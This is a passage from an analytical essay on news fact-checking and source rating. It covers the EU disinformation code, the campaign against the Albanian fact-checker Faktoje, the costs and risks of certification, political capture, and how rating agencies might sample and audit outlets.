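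But platforms choose whether to sign the code and which commitments to accept. X left the code in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. Auditors cannot find a platform in breach of a commitment it did not accept, although the act still requires the largest platforms to deal with serious risks by some means.

American pressure on big technology companies may also affect the European fact-checkers they fund. Full Fact's *Fighting misinformation* (2026) says that these companies cut its funding "to avoid becoming targets themselves". The claim comes from a fundraising appeal, and the companies may have had other reasons, such as saving money.

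Fact-checkers' openness can also be used against them. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), published on October 30, describes a campaign against the network's Albanian member Faktoje and its director, Klodiana Kapo. Several media outlets circulated articles that used Faktoje's published accounts to question its funding, management and independence. Faktoje links the attacks to its work for Meta's programme, where it had debunked misleading stories about people taking part in protests.

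Journalists have every right to ask who funds a fact-checker, which is why accreditation requires fact-checkers to publish the answer. EFCSN says the articles stripped the figures of context but gives no example in its statement, so outsiders cannot judge how misleading they were. EFCSN is right, though, that there is an imbalance, because accredited organisations must publish their accounts while those who attack them often publish nothing about their own. If this makes fact-checkers reluctant to seek accreditation, readers will find it harder to tell them from imitators.

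### The case against certificates

Certification can entrench large publishers because much of its cost is fixed. If an audit cost €5,000, it would take a tenth of the income of a local site that earned €50,000 a year, but only a tiny share of a national newspaper's. If the local site went without certification, platforms and advertisers might treat the missing certificate as a warning.

The best argument that certificates help newcomers is that a cheap audit could shorten the time an unknown site needs to earn readers' trust. Whether they help depends largely on whether somebody subsidises small outlets, and on whether platforms distinguish a site that has failed an assessment from one that has never had one.

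Ratings can also harm outlets whose dissent from an official view turns out to have merit. In 2021 NewsGuard acknowledged that some of its reviews had been wrong to treat the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a debunked conspiracy theory. Schemes that examine only procedures avoid this mistake because they don't judge disputed facts, but they give good marks to an outlet that follows its procedures and still gets important stories wrong.

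Political capture is the hardest of these objections to answer. Under Article 18, a platform that doubts whether an outlet is subject to a regulator can ask that regulator. Where a governing party controls the regulator, outlets friendly to the party could easily get a favourable answer. The risk comes from more than one side of politics. Jacobson mentions the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022. Its head, Nina Jankowicz, lost her post that year amid a campaign by critics. Many people would have worried about an official body with that name whoever ran it, and a later government would have inherited any powers it had.

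When there are several independent raters, a government would have to influence most of them to control the overall picture. Outsiders can also compare the ratings to spot an odd one. Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they generally agreed closely. This makes it unlikely that each rater was simply following its own politics, though all six could share a bias.

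Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, found that politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans rated news sources very similarly to professional fact-checkers. But people tended to distrust outlets they didn't know, so a system that relied on their ratings would favour well-known outlets even more than fact-checkers do.

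### Fact-checkers as rating agencies

One proposal is to turn fact-checkers into rating agencies that tell people how accurate each source is, as well as which statements are false. Its proposer hoped this would ease the lemons problem in news, but asked who would rate the agencies. The agencies could be captured, and the proposer did not know how to make people trust them in the first place.

Another participant in that discussion replied that fact-checkers already do some of this. If they have examined a prominent outlet for years and found few falsehoods, it is probably fairly reliable. This works less well for a small outlet, which may have a clean record because no fact-checker has looked at it.

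A proper rating would need a random sample of each outlet's articles, rather than only the claims that fact-checkers choose to examine. An agency would have to check about 760 articles from each outlet to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one with serious errors in 1% of its articles from one with serious errors in 3%. At an hour per article, that is 19 working weeks for one outlet. An agency could do this for a few dozen large publishers, but not for the thousands of small sites whose reliability readers know least about.

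An agency that rated publishers would also need customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top marks to many bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. An agency that charged publishers for ratings would face the same temptation to inflate them. If it charged readers, it would face the reluctance to pay that already limits fact-checking. Advertisers might pay, but in the United States, FTC orders now restrict how the largest advertising agencies could use the ratings.

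An agency that rates publishers is easier to check than the publishers themselves. It could publish its list of sampled articles with a verdict and evidence for each, so that anyone could recheck a few. If a tenth of the verdicts were wrong, someone who spent days, instead of months, rechecking 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The recheck would persuade only people who trust whoever did it, so an agency that wanted to convince its critics would do best to let them choose and check the 30 articles.
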